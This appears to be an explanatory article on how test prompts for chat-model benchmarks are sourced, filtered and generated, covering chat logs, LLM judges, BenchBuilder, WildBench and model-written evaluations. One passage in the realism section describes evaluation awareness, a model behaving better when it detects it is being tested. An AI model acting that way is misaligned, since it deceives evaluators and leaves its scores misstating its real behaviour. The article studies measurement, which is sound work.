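# Synthetic and web-derived prompts as test inputs for chat models

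## Where test prompts for chat models come from

A chat model is a language model trained to reply to a person's messages in a conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are well-known examples. To compare chat models, researchers send each one the same messages, called test prompts, and score the replies. A set of test prompts together with a scoring method is called a benchmark.

Researchers can write test prompts by hand, take them from real users' conversations with a chat model, fill in a fixed sentence frame, or have a language model write them. The choice affects the results, sometimes enough to change which of two models scores higher.

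### From a prompt to a ranking

Many benchmarks have an answer key. For MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice knowledge questions, a short program can check whether the model picked the right option. Open-ended benchmarks use requests that have no answer key, such as a request for help with a letter to a landlord, so someone has to judge the answers.

On Chatbot Arena, a public site that grew out of a research project at UC Berkeley, visitors type any message, read the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena, and it reports more than 5 million monthly users. But votes take too long to collect for a developer who wants to compare ten versions of a model in a week.

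The usual substitute is an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to use one. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a correct solution. On math questions, a GPT-4 judge accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

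Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 prompts from 2024, shows the whole chain. As its makers at LMSYS, the academic group behind Chatbot Arena, explained in LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, every model under test answers all 500 prompts. GPT-4-Turbo, the judge, compares each answer with the answer that one fixed opponent, an older GPT-4, gave to the same prompt. It chooses among five verdicts, from much better to much worse, and does this twice with the order of the answers swapped, so each model collects 1,000 judgments. A standard statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, then assigns every model a strength β such that

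$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

A model's published score is its win rate against the fixed opponent, calculated from these strengths. The opponent's own score is 50% by definition. To estimate the margin of error, LMSYS randomly resampled the judgments 100 times and recalculated the scores each time.

That procedure swaps the order of the answers because LLM judges have position bias, meaning they tend to favour the first answer or, less often, the second. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges pairs of very similar answers and then reversed the order, GPT-4 kept the same verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. Judges can also favour longer answers. When the same team padded answers with a reworded copy of a list they already contained, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. Despite these biases, GPT-4's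 verdicts matched human ones in over 80% of cases, about as often as people matched each other.

Those judges date from 2023, but *Reliability without Validity* (2026), which covers 541,000 judgments from 21 models, found that the problem persists. A judge can repeat its own verdicts very reliably and still have a severe position bias. For all 21 models, raw agreement was also 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement, because two judges who guess will often match. The 80% figure is probably inflated for the same reason. The wording of the judge's instructions also has an effect. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested five paraphrases of those instructions on four models. On a reading-comprehension task, the models' rank positions changed in 43% of the comparisons between wordings, though the size of the effect depended heavily on the task.

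### Why the choice of prompts decides what is measured

Even if the judge were perfect, the ranking would still depend on the prompts, because any prompt set is a small sample of what people could ask. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 language-model benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence for the claim people want to make with it. One of its examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score is poor evidence that a model can handle the same mathematics with awkward numbers.

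The mix of topics in a chat benchmark can change which model wins. *WildBench*, by Lin, Deng and colleagues, reports that AlpacaEval had 6% coding tasks, 3% mathematics and more than 20 separate requests for recipes, while coding and debugging made up over 57% of Arena-Hard-Auto. If a hypothetical model A beat model B on 70% of coding prompts and 40% of everything else, it would win about 57% of the time on a set with 57% coding (0.57 × 70 + 0.43 × 40), but about 42% on a set with 6% coding. A would win on the first set and B on the second, even with the same judge.

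Real shifts tend to be smaller than that. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) resampled benchmarks with different mixes of content and found that a model's accuracy moved by an average of 3.4 percentage points in English and 5 in Korean. The broad order of a leaderboard can stay the same after such shifts, but individual ranks often changed. A few points are enough to reverse the order of two models of similar quality. Developers care most about comparisons between such models, so the mix of prompts deserves as much scrutiny as the judge.

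### Four sources of prompts

The examples below are invented, and all four concern the same dispute over a rental deposit.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Human-written: a person writes the prompt for the purpose of testing | "A landlord keeps a tenant's whole deposit to repaint the flat after a two-year lease. Explain the tenant's options in a letter of under 150 words, without using the word 'unfair'." |
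| Web-derived: a real user sent the prompt to a chat model | "landlord kept my deposit for PAINT?? was there 2 yrs can he do that" |
| Templated: a fixed sentence frame with a slot for a topic or claim | Frame: "I believe that [claim]. Am I right?" Filled in: "I believe that landlords may keep a deposit to pay for repainting. Am I right?" |
| Model-generated, or synthetic: a language model writes the prompt | "I recently moved out of my apartment after a two-year lease, and my landlord is withholding my $1,200 security deposit to cover repainting. Could you explain my rights and outline the steps I should take?" |

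The differences go beyond style. The real user has not mentioned a country, and deposit law varies by country, so a good answer has to ask or hedge. The synthetic user has supplied the facts in good order. The human tester has added constraints that few tenants would think of but that make failures easy to spot. With the template, a researcher can change the claim and hold every other word constant, which is useful for isolating one cause and makes for a monotonous test. (Whether actual model-generated prompts are as tidy as this one is an empirical matter.)

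Two-thirds of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed drew on more than one source. New handcrafted items appeared in 43% of the benchmarks, items from earlier benchmarks in 43%, and items generated by a language model in 31%. The review covers language-model benchmarks of all kinds up to 2024, so the shares for chat benchmarks alone may differ. Sources can also mix within a single prompt, as when a model tidies up a user's message or a person picks the best ten of a hundred prompts that a model wrote.

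### From the Vicuna questions to the first chat logs

One of the first chat benchmarks was made using roughly that last procedure. In March 2023, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) announced an open chat model of that name and a test of 80 questions. GPT-4 generated the questions after careful prompting, and the team kept ten in each of eight categories, including roleplay, coding and Fermi problems (rough estimates of unknown quantities). GPT-4 also scored the answers out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 points against ChatGPT's 693, which was the source of the "90% ChatGPT quality" headline.

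LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific", which was fair, because GPT-4 both wrote the questions and graded the answers. Vicuna had also been trained on about 70,000 user-shared conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes along with GPT-4, so GPT-4 may have favored Vicuna's answers. Still, there were good reasons to try the method. The best chatbots could already answer the questions used to test Stanford's Alpaca, an earlier open model. Test questions might have leaked into training data, and new benchmarks were expensive to write.

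Three months later, much of the same team went back to writing prompts by hand. Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench has 80 two-turn conversations, again ten in each of eight categories. In a typical conversation, the user requests a travel blog post about Hawaii, then a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. The second turn tests whether a model can follow an instruction that refers to its earlier answer.

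A Stanford group (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) had meanwhile collected the messages that visitors typed into the public demo of Alpaca, but could not release them for privacy reasons. To imitate this real use in *AlpacaFarm*, they used the private messages as a guide and combined public test sets into a mixture on which models ranked much as they did on the demo messages. The mixture, which became AlpacaEval, has 805 instructions: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the 80 Vicuna questions, which GPT-4 wrote and which make up about a tenth of the set. A model's score is its win rate, the share of instructions on which the judge prefers its answer to that of a reference model.

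Real conversations were scarce until September 2023 because the companies that had them kept them private. That month, *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) released a million conversations between about 210,000 users and 25 models. The conversations took place from April to August on Chatbot Arena and a related demo site. Both sites were free, required no registration, and obtained consent through their terms of use. WildChat added a million more conversations, all with ChatGPT. Researchers could now have models search the logs for hard prompts, as in Arena-Hard-Auto and WildBench, or have a model write the whole test, as in the later Zero-shot Benchmarking.

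The first objection to writing test prompts by hand is usually the cost. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) cite GPQA, a set of about 500 very difficult science questions that cost over $120,000 to produce, or roughly $240 each. Most of that money paid specialists to write the questions and check each other's work. Li and colleagues estimated that GPT-4-Turbo could sort through 200,000 logged prompts for about $500.

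GPQA is an extreme case, however, because each question needs a single correct answer that experts can verify. Open-ended chat prompts don't, so writing the 80 MT-Bench conversations was surely far cheaper. For chat prompts, the stronger argument is that developers may train models on a fixed set once it is public, and its authors then have to start again. A steady stream of user messages, or a model that can produce new prompts on demand, makes the set much easier to replace.

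### Coverage, contamination, bias and realism

Cost alone does not make one source better than another. Four other properties matter for what a score is worth.

Coverage is how much of the range of real or relevant requests a prompt set includes, and in what proportions. The mix of requests relevant to a test can differ from the mix users really send. A company that wants to know how its typical customer will fare needs common requests at their natural frequency, while a safety tester may need thousands of examples of a request that one user in a million makes. Relying on convenient data often reduces coverage. Bean and colleagues found that 12% of benchmarks took all their items from easily available data, and another 27% took some that way.

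Contamination is the presence of test prompts, or close variants of them, in a model's training data. A contaminated model may score well because it has memorised the answers. Contamination can be accidental. Zheng and colleagues warned that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MMLU and MT-Bench, so a developer who trains on its real conversations may also be training on test questions.

A prompt set is biased if it leans systematically in some direction, so that its scores favour certain models or misstate how often a behaviour occurs. The bias can come from the people who wrote the prompts, the users who happened to visit a site, or the model that generated or selected the prompts. Visitors to Chatbot Arena often came to probe and compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes the conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M as evaluation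 sessions, with adversarial and sexually explicit prompts concentrated near the start. Real people wrote these messages, but they are a poor guide to what an office worker sends on an ordinary day. Bias in the prompts is separate from bias in the judge, so correcting one does not correct the other.

Realism is how closely test prompts resemble what users send, as judged by people, models or statistics. It matters partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its score won't reflect its behaviour in ordinary use. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to sort test prompts into test-like and deployment-like. The probe classed 15% of the original prompts as deployment-like. Random rewording left that share unchanged.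 When a language model rewrote the prompts to be more natural, the share rose to 26%, with about three quarters still classed as test-like.

These standards can conflict. The message about the deposit and the paint is highly realistic because a user actually sent it, but if it comes from a public chat log, any developer may already have trained on it. A tester can have a language model rephrase it, which makes an exact match with the training data unlikely, though a close variant still counts as contamination. The rewrite may well also fix the spelling and fill in the missing country, and then the prompt no longer tests how a model handles a vague and annoyed tenant. The tester could instead use only unaltered messages from unpublished logs. This keeps the prompts realistic and fresh, but only those who hold such logs can do it, and outsiders can't check the prompts for bias.

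## Selecting test prompts from chat logs

Benchmark makers who want real prompts rely mostly on two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, whose creators gave people free access to chat models in return for permission to release what they typed. A raw log makes a poor test because many of the messages are greetings, repeats or half-formed questions that most models handle about equally well. Benchmark makers therefore have to pick a few hundred prompts out of a million, which is too many to read by hand.

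### Free models in return for conversations

LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a site where visitors could talk to a single model, compare two models of their choice, or compare two anonymous ones, and it includes conversations from all three settings. Almost half of the conversations are with Vicuna-13B because it was the site's default. That hardly matters for a benchmark, since a researcher can discard the old answers and send the same prompts to newer models. Zheng and colleagues deliberately left in duplicates and low-quality messages so that the data would reflect what the site received.

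*WildChat* (2024) collected conversations through a free ChatGPT service on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. Users consented in two steps to the collection of their transcripts and request headers (technical details a browser sends with a message). The first release covered April 2023 to May 2024. The collection has since grown to 4,743,336 conversations up to the end of July 2025, according to its dataset page, *WildChat 4.8M Full*. Most researchers will use the smaller version of about 3.2 million conversations described in *WildChat 4.8M bucket*, which leaves out 1,543,476 that automatic filters flagged as toxic.

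### Arena-Hard-200

Zheng and colleagues also made an early benchmark from their own logs. They took conversations in which visitors had compared two models, then used GPT-3.5-Turbo to rate each prompt from 1 to 10 for how well it would test problem-solving, creativity and truthfulness. They give a request to explain gravity to a ten-year-old as an example of a good prompt, because the answer has to be both correct and simple.

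The prompt ratings were checked against votes that visitors had already cast. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5-Turbo 52% of the time on 50 prompts rated above 8, but only 22% of the time on 50 prompts rated below 2, where the rest were ties or losses. Fifty prompts is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to produce a 30-point gap.

The team then kept the 200 prompts that GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude-2 and GPT-4 all rated 9 or higher. With GPT-4 as the judge, this set, Arena-Hard-200, showed larger gaps between proprietary and open models than MT-Bench did. But a single rating is hard to interpret, because a 9 could mean that a prompt is difficult, clear or merely interesting. The method also doesn't limit how many of the 200 prompts can be about the same topic.

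### BenchBuilder step by step

BenchBuilder, the pipeline that Li and colleagues used to make Arena-Hard-Auto, replaces the single rating with seven yes/no questions and spreads the selection over many topics. It works like this:

1. The pipeline starts with 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and removes duplicates, non-English messages and conversations of more than one turn.
2. An embedding model turns each remaining prompt into a long list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. One algorithm (UMAP) shortens the lists and another (HDBSCAN) groups the prompts that lie close together. This produces about 4,000 topics, and a language model gives each one a name.
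3. GPT-4-Turbo labels each prompt for seven qualities. The number of qualities that the prompt has, from 0 to 7, is its quality score.
4. The pipeline drops every prompt that scores below 6 and every topic with an average score below 5. More than 500 topics survive.
5. It picks 250 of these topics at random and draws two prompts from each, which makes 500.

Repeats are common enough to need a step of their own. When LMSYS de-duplicated the votes on Chatbot Arena in 2024, about 8.6% of them disappeared, according to LMSYS's *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena* (2024). The topic average in step 4 must include the prompts that fail the cut of 6, since otherwise no average could fall below 5. (LMSYS gave the topic threshold as 6 when it announced the pipeline, so the exact rule is a little uncertain.)

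Li and colleagues published the labels for a few prompts. The table shows two of these prompts, a greeting and a physics problem in which the task is to find an accelerating airplane's final speed and the force. The last column shows the invented message about a rental deposit from the previous section ("landlord kept my deposit for PAINT??"), with the labels that a strict reader might give it.

| Quality | "Yo, what up my brother" | Airplane problem | Deposit message |
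|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity: it requests a well-defined output | No | Yes | No |
| Domain knowledge: it tests knowledge of a subject | No | Yes | Yes |
| Complexity: it has several parts or layers | No | Yes | No |
| Problem-solving: the model must work something out, not recite it | No | Yes | No |
| Creativity: it needs a creative approach | No | No | No |
| Technical accuracy: the answer has to be precise | No | Yes | Yes |
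| Real-world application: it relates to practical life | No | Yes | Yes |
| Quality score | 0 | 6 | 3 |

The airplane problem passes and the greeting fails, as they should. The deposit message also fails, although a real tenant could well send it. The question "Who was the president of the US in 1975" is perfectly clear, but it fails because it has only four of the seven qualities.

When GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled 75,000 Arena prompts, only 17.9% met the cutoff of six qualities, and 0.2% had all seven. The average prompt had about 3.4. Almost every prompt that passes lacks exactly one quality, so the cutoff excludes whole kinds of request. A wedding speech, for example, calls for creativity but hardly for technical accuracy or for problem-solving in BenchBuilder's sense. A request for one therefore loses two points and fails the cutoff, even if it would make a good test. Li and colleagues acknowledge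 that their seven qualities may favour technical subjects.

GPT-4-Turbo's labels were checked on 200 of the prompts against the majority vote of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was treated as correct. GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the majority 85.6% of the time. If that figure refers to single labels, GPT-4-Turbo disagreed on about one label in seven, or roughly one per prompt. One label is enough to lower a prompt's score from 6 to 5 and remove it from the benchmark. The check also can't reveal errors that all four models share.

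Labelling was cheap. The $500 estimate for GPT-4-Turbo assumes an average of 250 tokens per prompt (a token is a word or part of a word), or 50 million tokens in total. The cost falls to about $45 with Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model whose selection worked about as well. Both figures seem to leave out the explanations the annotator has to write for every quality, so the actual cost was probably higher. Li and colleagues also ran the pipeline on 150,000 WildChat prompts and built a second benchmark, Wild-Hard-Auto, from 250 prompts in the best 125 topics. Rankings from both benchmarks matched human voters' rankings more closely than rankings from random prompts in the same logs did.

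### What a strict filter gains and loses

Strict filtering is meant to keep the prompts that best separate stronger models from weaker ones. On an easy prompt, two good models both give a fine answer, so the judge's choice between them is close to random. When Li and colleagues sampled 50 prompts at each quality score, GPT-4's win rate over the weaker Llama-2-70B-chat rose with the score. They saw the same trend with a pair of Claude models and a pair from Mistral.

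A made-up case shows how much a filter can save. Suppose model A beats model B in 70% of comparisons on the 17.9% of prompts that score 6 or more, and in exactly 50% on all the others. On a random sample of Arena prompts, A's win rate is

$$0.179 \times 0.70 + 0.821 \times 0.50 \approx 0.536$$

With one judgment per prompt and no ties, a tester would need about 750 random prompts for a 95% confidence interval around 53.6% to exclude 50%. With filtered prompts, about 20 would be enough. A developer who pays for every judgment will likely choose the filtered set, which is the right choice for finding out which model handles hard problems better.

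The win rate on the filtered set is a poor guide to what users will notice. A wins 70% of comparisons on that set, but its advantage on the site's ordinary traffic is under four points. The mix of harder and easier prompts can even reverse the result, as the share of coding prompts can. If A won only 44% of comparisons on the easier prompts, B would be slightly ahead overall.

Including extra hard prompts and then weighting each group by its real share does little to achieve both benefits, because the easier prompts then get 82% of the weight, which brings their noise back into the result.

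Drawing two prompts from every selected topic distorts the mix of topics further, since a topic with 30 messages counts as much as one with 3,000. This makes sense if the goal is to cover many subjects, but the sample no longer reflects how often people bring them up.

### WildBench's gentler filter

Lin and colleagues tried to keep more of the natural mix when they built WildBench from WildChat. They first removed messages of fewer than 10 or more than 3,000 tokens, conversations of more than five turns, and anything toxic or not in English. They also dropped near-duplicates and kept only the last conversation from each device to get a wider range of users.

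GPT-4-Turbo and two Claude 3 models then rated the difficulty of each task on a five-point scale. Lin and colleagues excluded a task only if all three models rated it easy or very easy. They sampled 1,500 of the rest, keeping categories such as coding and planning in roughly the same proportions as in WildChat. GPT-4-Turbo then summarised what each user wanted, and people reviewed the summaries to remove nonsensical tasks, which left 1,024. The WildChat team held 14,743 conversations back from its public release so that WildBench could use unpublished ones.

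This filter removes much less than BenchBuilder's, and it keeps the earlier turns of a conversation. However, matching the categories corrects only the mix of subjects. WildBench can have a natural share of coding tasks while each one is harder than a typical coding request in WildChat.

Requests in the middle of a conversation can be hard to judge. In one WildBench task, the user wants a spreadsheet formula that finds the last matching value on another sheet. The chatbot gives a formula that doesn't work, then repeats it, and the user asks for an alternative. To help the judge, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 questions for every task, and people reviewed the lists. The questions for this task include whether the new formula meets the user's original need and whether it would run in Excel or Google Sheets.

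WildBench also compares each model with three opponents of different strengths, whereas Arena-Hard-Auto uses one. WildBench counts a narrow win as a tie when the winning answer is much longer, to limit the judge's bias towards long answers.

### Users' follow-up messages as grading criteria

In *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that WildBench's checklists, which a model derives from each request, can contain only what the model thinks the user wanted. Their benchmark, ExpectBench, takes its criteria from users' follow-up messages instead.

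Suppose the tenant with the repainted flat received a general explanation of deposit law and replied, "ok but im in texas, just write me the letter". The reply shows that the first answer lacked Texas law and a letter ready to send. In ExpectBench, a new model would receive the tenant's original request, and a judge would score its answer from 1 to 5 on each of those points.

The full set has 12,000 such cases from WildChat's 4.8 million conversations, half for training and half for testing. They cover nine languages and contain 34,876 expectations, an average of 2.91 per case. The judge is GPT-4o. On a sample of 283 expectations, its scores correlated at 0.963 with those of four human annotators, and its chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.626 (1 is perfect agreement).

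GPT-4o was also the best of the six models tested, with an average of 2.72 out of 5. The other five were open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than leading systems, so we can infer little from these scores about the best models of late 2026. The method also lowers scores, because each criterion is something a ChatGPT model had just failed to provide, and the set excludes users who were satisfied with the first answer and left.

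In a separate test, the models had to predict the expectations from the first message alone. Even with ten guesses per message, the best model covered only about 40% of them. Li and colleagues conclude that models often fail to infer what users value. That is surely part of the reason, but nobody could have guessed Texas from the tenant's first message. People also think of new wishes while they read an answer. These are hard to distinguish from wishes they had all along, even though ExpectBench leaves out changes of topic and vague remarks. Having people guess from the same first messages would show how much of the missing 60% was predictable.

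Even so, follow-up messages are valuable evidence because they come from someone who needed the answer, unlike BenchBuilder's seven qualities and WildBench's checklists.

### Which sets are still in use

LMSYS promised frequent new versions when it announced Arena-Hard-Auto in April 2024. Version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code repository. It uses two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, as judges. The creative-writing set fills a gap, because few such requests could have passed the original filter.

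WildBench went through two versions, in March and May 2024. It is still a point of reference, as ExpectBench's criticism of it shows, but conversations from that period predate most of what people now do with chat models.

The raw WildChat logs are still a standard research source. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) starts from the 478,498 English conversations in the original release, excludes immediate refusals and anything tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and then samples 100,000. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) also uses WildChat, and describes LMSYS-Chat-1M's metadata (the information stored alongside each conversation) as limited. Zheng and colleagues considered releasing new LMSYS conversations every quarter, but said they would need sponsors to pay for the releases.

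*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily conversations late in the 4.8-million-conversation version of WildChat. It uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of what it calls non-conversational activity. A benchmark maker who samples at random from the most recent year may be collecting automated traffic instead of real users' requests.

### Personal data and the limits of consent

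People tell chat models a great deal about themselves and others. *Trust No Bot*, an analysis of personal disclosures in WildChat, detected personal data in about half of translation requests. People often need translations of letters and official forms, which can contain such data.

Both teams tried to remove personal information from their data. The WildChat team used Presidio, a Microsoft tool that detects details such as names and phone numbers. Zheng and colleagues say they made their best efforts to remove conversations that contain personal information. LMSYS says on the dataset's page that it is still improving the redaction, and it invites researchers who want the raw conversations to fill in a form about their intended use.

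A site's consent form can't obtain consent from other people whose writing appears in a user's chats. A user who pastes in a colleague's email for translation has agreed to its release, but the colleague hasn't.

Removing names also doesn't make users anonymous. WildChat replaces each internet address with a hash, a code that is always the same for the same address, so anyone can group the conversations that probably came from one person and see the country and state. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* uses this link to study how people's habits change over time, though it treats the results for individual users with caution. Benchmark testers can also use the link to limit how many prompts come from one user. But if someone mentions their job in one conversation and their daughter's school in another, the two together may be enough to identify them.

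Correcting a dataset after its release doesn't change the copies that others have already downloaded, or the benchmarks they have made from them. In August 2025 the WildChat team added a scan that removes verified secrets, such as working passwords and access keys, from its conversations. By then, about a million of the conversations had been public for more than a year.

Some newer collections don't ask users for consent to research. By September 2026, *sharetrawl* had gathered 244,484 conversations that users of nine platforms had made public through share links. Someone who creates a link so that a friend can read a conversation may never have thought of researchers. Anyone who downloads the collection must agree to delete any conversation that the maintainers report has been taken down. The maintainers update it weekly because, they say, public chat datasets lag 6 to 12 months behind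 live traffic. WildChat's newest conversations date from July 2025.

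## Having models write the test prompts

A chat log contains only what its users asked, so a tester who needs 500 prompts in Korean, or a hundred about a sofa that went on sale last week, may find almost none there. A language model can write them in minutes.

The simplest way to have a model write test prompts is to describe the test and ask for questions. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025) tried this with GPT-4o mini in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* and compared the questions with three established benchmarks. The generated questions stayed on the subject and tested a wider range of skills. But their wording and content were less varied, more of them were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and the hardest ones were too easy. Most generation methods try to fix these faults by giving the tester more control over what the model writes.

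### Growing a pool from seed prompts

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, wanted cheap training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model that could barely follow instructions. They used a loop:

1. The team and their labmates write 175 tasks by hand. These seed prompts form the first pool.
2. A program draws eight tasks from the pool, normally six human-written and two model-written, and GPT-3 writes new ones like them.
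3. GPT-3 adds an answer to each new task and, where the task needs one, an input, such as a sentence to correct.
4. Filters remove tasks that are too long or too short, that mention images or graphs, or that overlap too much with a task already in the pool.
5. The surviving tasks join the pool, and the loop starts again.

This produced 52,445 instructions. The overlap filter uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them. The filter keeps a new instruction only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction in the pool.

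The filter compares wording, which is a crude guide to meaning. Suppose the pool contains "Write a letter asking a landlord to return a deposit". The filter would reject "Write a letter asking a landlord to repair a boiler", a different task, because eight of its ten words match in order, giving a score of 0.8. It would accept "Help me get my deposit back from my landlord", which is nearly the same request but scores about 0.1.

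One member of the team checked a random sample of 200 tasks. The instruction made sense in 92% of them, the input suited it in 79%, and the answer was acceptable in 58%. When the task was to detect grammar errors, for example, GPT-3 usually wrote an input sentence without any. For tasks with a fixed set of labels, Wang and colleagues therefore had it choose the label first and then write an input to match.

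They considered this much error tolerable, since a model can still learn from a partly correct answer. In a test with an answer key, the same errors would lower good models' scores. An open-ended chat benchmark can leave out the generated answers, but its prompts must still make sense.

The loop also can't easily move beyond its seed tasks. Six of the eight examples in each request come from the same 175 tasks, all written by members of one university's research group. Most of the new instructions shared little wording with the seeds, but if the group never thought to include an angry tenant, for example, the model probably won't produce many either.

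### From training data to test questions

Wang and colleagues used the generated tasks only for training. To test the trained model on new kinds of request, they had experts write instructions by hand. (AlpacaEval's 252 Self-Instruct prompts come from this handwritten set.)

But a pool of varied tasks can also serve as a test once someone removes the answers. In March 2023 LMSYS found the questions GPT-4 wrote for Vicuna hard enough to challenge the weaker models of the day, but it has since marked the set as deprecated and calls its questions "relatively easy". The replacement was the handwritten MT-Bench, whose categories came from two months of Chatbot Arena prompts, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023).

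Test data has to meet requirements that training data doesn't. Yuan and colleagues set ten criteria for a generated benchmark, six of which are specific to testing. For example, the benchmark's difficulty labels should be correct, and scores on it should agree with scores on a human-made benchmark of the same skill.

### Starting from a description of a trait

Perez and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, used models to write tests of model behavior, such as whether a model expresses a certain attitude. A researcher describes a trait, a model writes test items for it, a filter removes the poor ones, and crowdworkers (people paid for small online tasks) check the quality of the result. The team made 154 datasets this way.

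For an invented trait such as "sides with tenants against landlords", an item might be the statement "Landlords should have to prove every deduction from a deposit". The model under test says whether it agrees, and a label records that agreement counts as evidence of the trait. A crowdworker reviewing one item at a time can check that the statement is relevant and the label is right, but will find it much harder to notice that 300 statements make the same point or that the description left out half of the trait. Later comparisons found faults in the data.

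*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer tool that also starts from a description of a behaviour but generates whole conversations. One model interprets the description, and another invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour. A third plays the user (and any software tools) in a conversation with the model under test, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. The same model can fill several of these roles. A setting controls variety: at 0.2, a suite of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios and four altered versions of each. The number of tests in a suite is therefore hard to interpret without knowing this setting.

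Gupta and colleagues tested whether the generated tests can detect a trait by instructing models to show one of ten odd behaviours and comparing them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model already showed about as often as the instructed one. This is good evidence that the tests respond to the trait, but it can't show that the measured rate is correct, because nobody knows the true rate.

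The choice of model to write the scenarios also matters. When Gupta and colleagues had different models write political questions from the same description, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Two testers using the same description could therefore measure political bias with questions that slant differently. Gupta and colleagues ask users to publish their full settings, including the choice of models, with every result.

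### Filling in a form

In *Zero-shot Benchmarking*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) write one meta prompt, a prompt that asks a model to write another prompt, and use no example prompts. A program fills slots in the meta prompt at random from fixed lists. The English lists allow 9,832,320 combinations, so a benchmark of 500 prompts uses about one in 20,000 of them.

The table shows one possible draw, with real values from the lists.

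| Slot | Value drawn | Other values on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Real estate | Public health, Seoul, Poetry |
| Subtopic | Property management | Market analysis, Investment |
| Difficulty | Medium | Easy, Very hard, Arguably impossible to answer |
| Style | Rushed | Academic, Humorous, Poetic |
| Writer | College students | Children, Seniors, Experts |
| Writing proficiency | Low | High, Virtuoso |
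| Length | Short | Medium, Long |

The meta prompt also names the language and tells the model to follow these values strictly, keep the question open-ended and thought-provoking, and avoid anything that depends on one particular model's abilities. The model writes the prompt and a reference answer between fixed markers so a program can separate them. For the draw above, it might write "quick q, letting agent is keeping my WHOLE deposit for repainting?? lived there 2 yrs, what do i email them". The same subtopic with "Academic", "Experts" and "Long" in the slots would probably lead to an essay question about deposit law.

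Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 500 English prompts for about $5, or one cent each. Their tone varies widely. One, written in the voice of a bored child in Sydney at 3 a.m., starts "omg omg can u tell me where is the most FUNNEST place". Another asks how electric vehicles are disrupting car manufacturing and requests examples, a forecast for 2030 and supporting market trends. It reads like an exam question, perhaps because the model was asked to be thought-provoking.

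The slots prevent most repetition, but the method does little to catch bad prompts afterwards. Claude gave every prompt a safety score from 1 to 6, and four of the English ones scored 3 or lower, including the child's. The scores inform users of the set, but no prompts are removed because of them. A wrong reference answer does less harm than a wrong answer key would, because the judge scores each answer on a general six-point scale.

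For other tasks, the tester only has to change the form. The translation form requires a source text and a reference translation. The form for models that accept images has no slots for topic or style. Instead, the generator gets a random photograph to write about.

### Variety, size and the choice of generator

Pombal and colleagues tested the parts of their method by changing one at a time. They measured each version by its pairwise accuracy, the share of model pairs that it ranks in the same order as Chatbot Arena does. The full English version reached about 85%.

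Adding more slots to the meta prompt improved pairwise accuracy by more than 6 points in some setups. Accuracy also rose quickly over the first 100 prompts, but the next 400 added only about 2.5 points. For a tester with a small budget, adding slots is therefore a better first step than generating more prompts.

They also replaced the model that wrote the prompts and the model that judged the answers. The table gives the pairwise accuracy for some of the combinations.

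| Model that wrote the prompts | Judge: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Judge: Llama-3.3-70B | Judge: Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.3% | 77.9% | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 79.2% | 82.7% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.1% | 77.9% | 76.6% |

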